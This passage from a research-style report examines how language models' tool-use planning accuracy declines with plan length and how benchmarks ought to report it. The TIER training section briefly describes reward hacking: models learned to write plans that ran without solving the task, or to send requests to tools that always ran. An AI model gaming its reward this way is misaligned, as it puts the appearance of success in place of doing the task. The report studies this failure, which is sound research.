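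p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the whole task. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was around one in 1,000, for which the formula gives:

| Required lead (k) | Errors per step after voting | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

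Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. The product rule still applies to their system, but its errors are so rare that the curve is nearly flat for a million steps.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s), slightly faster than the number of steps. The run still needed more than three million responses. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

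The cost rises steeply if each response has to contain several moves. Under the paper's formula, a model with 99% accuracy per move would cost about twice as much if it made 100 moves at a time, and about 17,000 times as much if it made 1,000. Long answers nearly always contain an error, so the system would have to collect a huge number before enough agreed.

Making one move at a time also keeps the error rate from rising during a run. Each call gives the model only the current position, not a long history that might contain its own mistakes. In tests before the full run, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

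The model rarely got the same step wrong twice. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding badly formatted responses reduced the number of such steps, which suggests that confused reasoning often comes with bad formatting. One move took 18 votes to settle, and in two of the wrong responses the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

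The result refutes the claim that language models can't complete very long tasks, but it shows much less about planning. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and every step had one short answer that a program could compare with other answers. Most tool-use plans have none of these advantages. In the flood plan, the hard part may be recognizing that a conversion step is needed. If the model misses that step on every attempt, voting will select the wrong plan.

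The same team took a step toward removing this limit in a preliminary experiment on multiplication. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem into simpler ones, and other copies of the model voted on the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit by six-digit ones. Ways to split multiplication problems are well known, though, so the model may have had little to discover.

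### How often to look at the results

An error or an empty result from a tool can reveal a mistake. A model that reads each result before choosing its next call has the most chances to notice mistakes this way. If this feedback reduces the compounding of errors, accuracy should fall more slowly with depth for a model that plans step by step than for one that writes the whole plan in advance.

Otani and colleagues tested this on questions about databases and Wikipedia articles. They compared a step-by-step planner with an advance planner that revised its plan only when a call failed. Both could make up to 30 calls and retry up to eight times after failures.

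The two planners were about equally accurate. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, their accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. Two of the exceptions favored advance planning and one favored planning step by step:

| Model and dataset | Plan in advance | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, KQA Pro | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, KQA Pro | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% |
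| Gemini 3 Flash, GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, combined Wikipedia questions | 51.7% | 61.5% |

Step-by-step planning did not make deep tasks easier either. Otani and colleagues estimated the effect of depth separately for each planner in 12 comparisons. Depth hurt the step-by-step planner significantly more in two of them and significantly less in none. Planning step by step also used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens, because the model had to process the instructions and tool descriptions again before every call.

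Gemini 3 Flash did worse when working step by step partly because it kept repeating calls that had failed. On the Wikipedia questions, it repeated a call with the same inputs in 45.5% of tasks, compared with 5.9% when it planned in advance. In one case, it searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, and ran the same search again. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to rewrite the rest of the plan makes a model more likely to change its approach, whereas choosing only the next call makes it more likely to retry.

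Both planners received feedback when a call failed, so the experiment only compares how often models look at results. It doesn't predict what would happen in DisasterBench, where the model gets no feedback. The advance planner would miss an error that didn't make a call fail, such as a search that returned facts about the wrong person. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks with fairly stable tools and accept that step-by-step planning may be better when a model has to explore.

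### When the tools fail

*PlanBench-XL* (June 2026) tests models on 327 online-shop tasks that do require exploration, such as tracing a payment from a delivery record. The model can't see the full list of 1,665 tools, so it has to search by describing the information it has or wants. Each search returns at most 30 tools. Many are decoys, described as outdated or unreliable. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls, and the model has 100 turns to find the answer.

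Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.1% of tasks right, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. Accuracy generally fell as the shortest solution got longer. Grading against a single stored plan can't explain this decline, because any route to the right answer counts.

To test recovery, the researchers replaced some useful tools with faulty or misleading ones, always leaving at least one working route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when roughly one route remained, and to 11.36% when only the longest route did. Accuracy was much higher when the one remaining route was the shortest, so the models had difficulty with the length of the route as well as with having few options.

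The type of fault also mattered. Some replacement tools returned an error message, some did a different but related job, and some returned a nonsensical value without warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. These silent faults did the most damage. Models never passed on an error message as if it were data, but after calling a silently faulty tool, GPT-5.4 used the false value in a later call 56% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B did so 76% of the time.

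### Why feedback doesn't ensure recovery

Feedback can help only if it reveals the error, the model notices it, and the model finds a better action. Suppose a model reads every tool result, but the results reveal only half of its errors, and it repairs 60% of those. It then repairs only 30% of its errors overall. With a 10% error rate per step before repairs, success on ten-step plans rises from 35% to 48%.

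In one *PlanBench-XL* experiment, the model didn't have to notice its own failure. Whenever it tried to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to continue exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than five percentage points and stayed far below their accuracy without blocking. The test was generous because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide when to intervene, but they didn't tell the model where it had gone wrong.

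The models often failed to use helpful tools they had already found. *PlanBench-XL* counts a call as progress if it produces a new value needed on some valid route. For 78% of the calls that made no progress in failed runs without blocking, the model had already found at least one tool that could have helped, so more searching wouldn't fix this. Models tended to choose tools from their most recent searches, even when an earlier search had turned up a better one.

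Models also differed in how their failed runs ended. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77% of its failed runs, excluding those with formatting errors, even though the prompt stated that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without making progress in 91% of its failures. Asking a model to continue might help when it gives up, but would only prolong a search that is making no progress.

The researchers also report that the model had got back on track after a useless call in only 3% of failures. They take this as a sign that models rarely recover, but the figure excludes runs where the model recovered and went on to solve the task, so it is weak evidence of how often models recover.

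Better-organized feedback can help a model more than a plain instruction to continue. In FuncBenchGen, for example, restating the values found so far halved GPT-5's failures on five-call tasks.

### Training with different rewards

Training can lower the error rate itself. Kulkarni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on multi-step tool use. For each request, the model wrote eight plans, a program scored them, and training made the better-scoring plans more likely. The researchers kept the model and training method the same and changed only the scoring, or reward.

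The simplest reward depends on whether the plan is in the right format and produces the right final answer. It accepts any valid route but treats nearly all failures alike. This is a problem when the model almost never succeeds, because training needs differences between the scores of the model's eight attempts at a task. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail about 92% of the time, and the final answers then give the model nothing to learn from.

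A second reward, from an earlier method called ToolRL, gives partial credit for matching a reference plan, so a nearly correct plan scores higher than a badly wrong one. But it also penalizes valid plans that differ from the reference. For example, if a user wants Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2, the model can filter by cuisine or by rating first. Both orders give the same list, but the one that doesn't match the reference earns a lower reward.

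Kulkarni and colleagues propose a reward called TIER, which gives partial credit without using a reference plan. A program checks the plan against the tools' own definitions, runs it, and awards up to ten points:

- one point if it can read the plan
- up to three points for real tool names, correct parameter names and correct data types
- one point if every call runs
- five points if the final answer is right

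A plan that runs perfectly but gives the wrong answer therefore gets half the maximum score. The answer has a large weight because, when the weight was smaller, the model learned to write plans that ran without solving the task.

The trained models were tested on DepthBench. The table also shows untrained Qwen3-8B and GPT-5, which both received three worked examples in the prompt.

| Calls | Trained on final answer | Trained on reference plans | Trained with TIER | Untrained Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
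|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 90% | 99% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 15% | 98% | 72% | 96% |
| 3 | 3% | 17% | 100% | 60% | 97% |
| 4 | 0% | 24% | 93% | 70% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 58% | 95% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 60% |

With TIER, accuracy was at least 90% at every plan length. It fell from 99% to 90%, which is a steeper drop than compounding alone predicts, since a 99.4% success rate per call gives about 96% at six calls. However, the test has too few long plans to rule out chance. With either of the other rewards, the same model failed almost completely on longer plans. When the researchers removed part of TIER, either the checks on names and types or the check that every call runs, accuracy fell to zero at five and six calls. Without the checks on names and types, the model learned to send most requests to a few tools that always ran, whether or not they helped.

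Kulkarni and colleagues blame the failure of reference matching on its penalty for valid alternatives. The penalty probably explains only part of the failure, because accuracy was already down to 15% at two calls, where there are few alternatives to penalize. The model trained on reference plans also scored 48% on NESTFUL, compared with 68% for the TIER model. NESTFUL's mathematics problems average about five calls, so the reference-trained model could evidently combine several calls, and something about DepthBench or its format must have contributed to the zeros.

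### How far the training result extends

The published percentages imply that DepthBench's test set has 480 one-call tasks but only ten with five calls and ten with six. TIER's 90% at each of those lengths therefore means nine tasks out of ten, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98%. Nine out of ten is still clearly better than zero out of ten, but it doesn't establish that the small model is better than GPT-5 at six calls, where GPT-5 got 60%.

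GPT-5's drop from 95% at five calls to 60% at six may be due to the new branching patterns in the six-call tasks rather than their length. The comparison also favors the TIER model, which was trained on 944 tasks from the same benchmark, whereas GPT-5 was given only three examples. The TIER model can't have memorized the tools in the test, because none of them appeared in training, but it may have learned the format and general design that the training and test tasks share.

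The choice of training algorithm mattered too. With the same reward but a different algorithm, DAPO, the model got 76% at three calls, 100% at five and 70% at six. A second alternative stayed at 95% or above at every length. The reward therefore works with several algorithms, but not all of them produce the nearly flat curve.

Gains on an outside benchmark were much smaller. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, TIER training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 33% to 39%. When Kulkarni and colleagues used the same reward with two much larger collections of training tasks, the multi-turn score fell to 24% and 21%, both below the untrained model's score. They attribute this partly to plans in one collection that contradicted the tool definitions, and to too few examples per tool in the other.

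Rewards based on execution also require tasks with known answers and tools that can run safely thousands of times. This is easy to arrange for a simulated restaurant search but not for a tool that charges a credit card.

### What would help on DisasterBench

Each of these methods can flatten the curve under the right conditions. Voting works best when steps are small and errors are random, feedback when tool failures are visible and the model can easily find another route, and training when the practice tasks resemble the real ones.

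DisasterBench meets few of these conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's results on DisasterBench's four-call tasks correspond to a step accuracy of about 86%. Getting 90% of those plans right would require removing about four-fifths of the errors at each step. Three independent votes per step would raise whole-plan accuracy to about 80%, but the errors are probably not independent. The most common first error is a wrong tool, and a model that misunderstands a tool's description is likely to misunderstand it on every attempt.

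Running the tools would probably reveal some mistakes, such as a skipped conversion in the flood plan. But a tool for restoring low-light images might accept a foggy image and return a poor result without warning. Training with execution rewards would also require running the tools, which is the same practical obstacle that an outcome check faces.

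## How to report accuracy by depth

Many of the doubts about these results come from missing counts and breakdowns rather than flawed experiments. Researchers could settle many of them by publishing more of the data they already have.

### Why one average misleads

Suppose a model gets 95% of one-call tasks right, 80% of two-call tasks, 65% of three-call tasks and 50% of four-call tasks. Its overall score depends on how many tasks of each length a benchmark contains:

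| Calls | Accuracy | Share of tasks in benchmark A | Share of tasks in benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall score | | 80% | 65% |

The same model scores 15 points lower on benchmark B than on benchmark A. A second model that got 97%, 84%, 70% and 56% at the four lengths would beat the first at every length, but it could look worse if it were tested on benchmark B, where it would score 70%, and the first model were tested on benchmark A, where it scores 80%.

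The remedy is to choose one mix of lengths and apply it to every set of results. If A_d is the accuracy at length d and w_d is the weight given to that length, with the weights adding up to 1, the reweighted score is

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_DA_D

With equal weights, the first model scores 72.5% on either benchmark. Equal weighting removes only the effect of the mix, so if benchmark B also has more confusing tools, its scores will still be lower.

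Reweighting also needs enough tasks at every length. DisasterBench has three tasks with five or more calls, and each makes up 0.4% of the ordinary average. If that group had a quarter of the weight, each task would move the overall score by 8 points.

### How many tasks each point represents

If a model fails all three of those long tasks, its observed accuracy is 0%. The usual margin-of-error formula would then give a margin of zero, as if three failures proved that the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval works much better for small samples. For a share p of n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

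[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 56% for a model that solves 0 out of 3 tasks and 44 to 100% for one that solves 3 out of 3. These intervals overlap, so three tasks are too few to reliably tell the two models apart. Measuring accuracy to within about 10 points either way takes roughly 100 tasks at each length, and measuring it to within 5 points takes nearly 400.

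The published counts for DisasterBench make these calculations harder. Its counts by length add up to 205 tasks, but the benchmark has 233. The missing 28 should be plans with two to four calls, because Chen and colleagues count 167 of these while their breakdown by type implies 195. The chart of accuracy by length may omit the 28, or 167 may be a mistake.

Neither number shows how many tasks have exactly four calls, the length used for the benchmark's best-known result. The average lengths of the chains and branching plans imply only that there are at most about 70. If there are 70 and a model gets 40 right (57%), the interval is 45 to 68%. If there are only 20 and it gets 11 right (55%), the interval is 34 to 74%. Adding a row with the number of tasks at each length would let readers calculate the correct interval.

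### Why more models don't add tasks

DisasterBench's chart averages over all 14 models, so each planning method has 42 plans for the three longest tasks. Those plans all answer the same three requests, so including more models does not increase the number of tasks sampled.

Suppose all 14 models solve the first task, seven solve the second and none solve the third. The average is 21 out of 42, or 50%. If the 42 results were independent, the interval would be 36 to 64%. But a different set of three tasks could easily have all been like the first, or all like the third. Testing more models gives a better estimate of how hard these three tasks are, but no information about other long tasks.

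Resampling by task, a form of the bootstrap, takes this into account:

1. At each length, draw as many tasks as the benchmark has there, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. Whenever a task comes up, include all its results, from every model, method and run.
3. Recalculate the accuracy at each length.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

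In the example, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three tasks. One gives 0% accuracy and another gives 100%. Each has a 3.7% probability, more than the 2.5% that the procedure cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from 0 to 100%. When comparing two models, researchers should use the same drawn tasks for both, so that an unusually easy draw helps both equally.

Resampling doesn't work when every result is the same. If all three results are failures, every new sample also contains three failures, so the interval is again 0 to 0%. For a single model on a handful of tasks, the Wilson interval is safer.

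Tasks can also be versions of one another. In TRAJECT-Bench, He and colleagues built the sequential tasks from hand-written templates, with about five requests per template. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, turned 300 tasks into 1,500 by adding two, four, six, eight or ten irrelevant tools to each. Researchers should resample the templates or original tasks, keeping all versions of each together. DisasterBench has a milder form of the problem, since some of its single-call tasks use the same tool.

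### Measures to print beside exact match

Exact match doesn't show how far a failed plan got. *GRAFT* defines two measures that do. Let cᵢ be the number of calls that a plan gets right before its first error, and Lᵢ the length of the reference plan. The average correct prefix length is the mean of cᵢ over all tasks. Prefix accuracy at K is the share of plans with at least K correct calls at the start, counting only tasks whose reference plan has K calls or more:

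PA@K = (number of tasks with cᵢ ≥ K) / (number of tasks with Lᵢ ≥ K)

*GRAFT* checks only the names and order of the tools, but the same formulas work when the scorer also checks the bindings.

Restricting each prefix score to sufficiently long tasks matters because shorter tasks can lower the score. Ma, Zhou and colleagues report similar prefix scores for PhysTool-Bench, each with a Wilson margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first three tools right on 13.9% of tasks, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. That margin implies about 2,180 tasks, which appear to include some that need only two tools. No model can get three tools right on those, so the score probably understates Gemini's accuracy on tasks that need at least three.

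A different weakness of average prefix length is that longer reference plans allow longer correct prefixes. The Llama-3.2-3B model trained in *GRAFT* matched 65.2% of plans on one dataset and 62.4% on another, but its average correct prefix was 1.75 calls on the first and 2.62 on the second. Plans in the first dataset have at most five calls, compared with eight in the second. Researchers should therefore report the average separately for each plan length.

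A small invented example shows how these measures fit together. A model attempts 20 tasks that each need a chain of four calls:

| Stage | Plans still correct before it | Plans still correct after it | Step accuracy (95% interval) | First failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | 20 | 18 | 90% (70–97%) | 2 |
| Call 2 | 18 | 15 | 83% (61–94%) | 3 |
| Call 3 | 15 | 12 | 80% (55–93%) | 3 |
| Call 4 | 12 | 10 | 83% (55–95%) | 2 |
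| Stopping | 10 | 9 | 90% (60–98%) | 1 |

Exact match is 9 out of 20, or 45%. The last row is needed because one plan made four correct calls and then added a fifth. Multiplying the five step accuracies also gives 45%, which is a useful check on the counts.

Prefix accuracy at one, two, three and four calls is 90%, 75%, 60% and 50%. The average correct prefix length is the sum of these accuracies, or 2.75 calls. The hazard appears to double from 10% at the first call to 20% at the third, but with only 20 tasks, the intervals are far too wide to establish this.

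Suppose the researchers then run all 20 plans and find that 11 give the right result: the nine exact matches, the plan with the needless fifth call, and one that used a different but suitable tool. The outcome-check score is 55%. They should also count the first failures by type, for example six wrong tools, four wrong bindings and one extra call.

None of these measures can replace the others. *GRAFT* also reports how often neighboring tools in a plan form a permitted connection. One earlier method scored 1.00 on this measure with Llama-3.2-3B, meaning every connection was permitted, but matched the reference plan on only 18% of tasks in one dataset.

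### Repeated runs

A second run shows whether the model can repeat its successes. Suppose that in the example it gets ten plans exactly right the second time, including seven of the original nine. Its average over the two runs is 47.5%, with 35% of tasks right both times and 60% right at least once.

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. For example, if two models both average 50% over four runs, one might solve the same half of the tasks every time, while the other has an even chance on every task in every run. The second model would solve only about 6% of tasks all four times but about 94% at least once. The first is much better for someone who has to rely on a single attempt, provided they know which tasks it can do.

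Chen and colleagues argue that most differences between methods in their single runs, often more than five points, are too large to be explained by random variation. But some of their conclusions depend on much smaller gaps. For example, they report that the strongest models do best with search-based planning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 171 tasks right with tree-of-thought and 169 with chain-of-thought, while GPT-5.4 got 153 right with RAP and 150 with ReAct. A second run could easily reverse either result.

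More runs don't make up for a shortage of tasks, though. If qᵢ is the model's chance of success on task i, the variance of its average score over n tasks and R runs is

[variance of qᵢ between tasks + (average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / R] / n

Extra runs of the same tasks average out only the variation between runs, while extra tasks also average out the variation between tasks. Suppose the variance between tasks is 0.15 and the variance between runs of the same task is 0.10. With 100 tasks run once each, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Running each task five times reduces it to about 8 points, but running 500 different tasks once each reduces it to about 4.

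### Designing a fair comparison

A depth curve should compare long and short versions of similar work, which can be made by cutting a long task into nested ones. The flood plan could provide a one-call task ending with the rainfall forecast, a two-call task ending with the converted data, a three-call task ending with the water depths, and the full task. The same tools then appear at several lengths, although the later tools appear only in the longer tasks. Starting some tasks partway along the chain, for example with a file of water depths, would put the later tools in short tasks too.

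DisasterBench's current tasks don't allow this comparison. The urban anomaly detector appears in 55 of them, but the tool that converts water depths to traffic speeds appears in only three, and five other tools appear in two each. A difference in accuracy between plan lengths may therefore partly reflect a difference in tools. Structure can also change with length, as it did in DepthBench's six-call tasks.

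Accuracy also depends on whether the model has access to every tool it needs. On the indirectly worded requests in TRAJECT-Bench, Claude 4 matched the reference tools 44.5% of the time when given all the tools for the relevant subject. When a search program chose 20 of those tools, exact match fell to about 3%. The program found only 58% of the required tools, and one missing tool makes an exact match impossible. Since each additional call needs another tool that the search can miss, accuracy would fall with plan length even if the model planned perfectly. Researchers who use such a search should report how often it found every required tool.

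Output and search limits can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues capped each reply at 8,192 tokens. Unreadable replies made up at most 0.2% of failures in their test, but a model that writes long reasoning may reach such a limit more often on long plans, so replies that were cut off, unreadable or refused should have their own column. They also limited RAP's search tree to a depth of five, although two of the benchmark's tasks need six and nine calls, and reduced its search budget for expensive models such as Gemini. Readers need to know such settings before blaming the model for a decline.

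The remaining choices are to state which measure of depth the curve uses, to count any valid call order or substitute tool as correct, and to plot the geometric prediction beside the observed accuracy. The prediction requires many one-call tasks, because any error in the measured one-call accuracy grows as plans get longer.

### What two broader benchmarks report

Besides exact match, TRAJECT-Bench reports the share of required tools that a model included and whether its arguments and final answer were right. On indirectly worded requests, Claude 3.7 included 55% of the required tools on average but chose the exact set only 13.5% of the time. Exact match alone would suggest that the model understood almost nothing about these requests.

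He and colleagues also removed tools that duplicated others, which reduces the number of valid alternatives. But their tasks start at three tools, so there is no one-call accuracy from which to calculate a geometric prediction. The steep fall they found between three and five tools could be due to ordinary compounding alone, or it could be steeper than compounding predicts.

Agent Planning Benchmark instead uses a language model to judge whether each plan is logically sound and would achieve the goal. The model is given a reference plan but accepts other plans that would work. It also grades the severity of any problems from 0 to 1 and sorts them into six types, such as breaking a constraint or inventing a tool.

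In one part of the test, models receive a partly completed task, including the tool results so far, and have to predict the next one, two or three steps. There are 300 cases for each. Sun and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, and their figures allow a comparison with the geometric prediction:

| Model | One step | Prediction for three steps | Observed for three steps |
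|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 64% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 56% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 75% | 42% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74% | 41% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69% | 32% | 33% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 60% | 22% | 21% |

Compounding explains nearly all of the decline for these models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat worse than predicted, but with 300 cases the gap could be due to chance. The result covers only three steps and assumes the judge is equally strict at each length. The prediction is still useful here, because without it a fall from 60% to 21% looks like a collapse in planning ability.

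Sun and colleagues also compared single-step predictions made early, in the middle and late in a task. This is close to measuring step accuracy by position, since the model always starts from a checked history. Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy was 68% early, 69% in the middle and 56% late. The share of answers in which it tried to finish too soon rose from 0.7% to 3% to 12% over the same stages, so much of its late decline came from misjudging when the task was complete. GPT-5 showed no such pattern, and its accuracy was 78% early, 87% in the middle and 82% late.

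Using a judge takes fewer resources than running the tools, but the judge's scores can overstate how much a plan has improved. Sun and colleagues had models revise their plans after criticism based on the benchmark's error types, then ran the original and revised plans in two simulated environments. In one of them, τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 43% to 83.5%, while the average reward for completing the tasks rose only from 0.62 to 0.69.

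### What full reporting costs

The methods that most need repeated runs are also the most expensive to run. Chen and colleagues say they ran each method only once because of the expense, which is a reasonable concern for RAP. It makes 50 to 200 requests per task, so a single RAP run over 14 models and 233 tasks takes between about 160,000 and 650,000 requests. Direct prompting, chain-of-thought and ReAct together take only about 15,000, but repeating them would reveal little because they used a setting that makes the model's output almost the same every time.

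Most of the other items cost almost nothing, because researchers can calculate them from plans they have already saved:

| What to report | Error it prevents | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of depth and number of tasks at each depth | Trusting a point that represents three tasks | None |
| Accuracy at each depth, with intervals | Mistaking chance or a different task mix for a difference in ability | None |
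| Plans still correct after each call | Mistaking tasks that are hard from the start for a decline during the plan | None |
| Type of first failure | Counting the effects of one mistake as several mistakes | None |
| Replies cut off, unreadable or refused | Mistaking an output limit for poor planning | None |
| Geometric prediction | Mistaking ordinary compounding for an extra weakness | None, given enough one-call tasks |
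| Outcome check | Counting working plans as failures | Running the tools |
| Repeated runs | Mistaking a lucky run for a reliable model | More model requests |
| Same tools and structure at each depth | Mistaking harder tools for the effect of length | Writing new tasks |

A reasonable minimum is the first six rows plus the saved plans, so that others can rescore them. Where the tools can't run, reviewers could check a random sample of failed plans for valid alternatives. If they read 100 of DisasterBench's 8,523 failures and found ten plans that should work, the true share of such plans among the failures would probably be between 6% and 17%. This check would take a few days of expert time and no new model requests.

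Repeating runs on a random subset of tasks is enough to show how much the results vary. Four extra runs of tree-of-thought on 50 tasks would take about 4,800 requests for one model.

### A model table

The table below shows what a full report could look like, using invented data. The imaginary benchmark has 100 chains at each depth (number of calls), all built from the same tools, and the model wrote each plan in advance.

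| | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exact match | 95% | 82% | 66% | 50% |
| 95% interval | 89–98% | 73–88% | 56–75% | 40–60% |
| Geometric prediction | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| Outcome check | 96% | 86% | 73% | 60% |
| Plans correct after each call | 96 | 93, 84 | 91, 79, 68 | 90, 75, 62, 52 |
| Average correct prefix (calls) | 0.96 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.79 |
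| First failure: tool / binding / wrong length | 3 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 7 / 2 | 18 / 13 / 3 | 27 / 20 / 3 |
| Cut off, unreadable or refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly right in all three runs | 91% | 74% | 55% | 38% |

With equal weights, the model's overall exact-match score is 73%, plus or minus about 4 points. Between one call and four, exact match falls by 45 points and the outcome-check score falls by 36, so the scoring rule accounts for 9 points of the exact-match drop. Accuracy at four calls is 31 points below the geometric prediction, and the interval is far too narrow for chance to explain that gap.

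The counts after each call help explain the gap. On four-call tasks, the model gets the first call right 90% of the time, compared with 96% on one-call tasks, so longer requests may be slightly harder from the start. Its step accuracy drops to 83% at the second call and stays at 83 to 84% for the third and fourth. The imaginary model therefore has more trouble with calls that depend on earlier ones, but it doesn't get steadily worse as the plan goes on.
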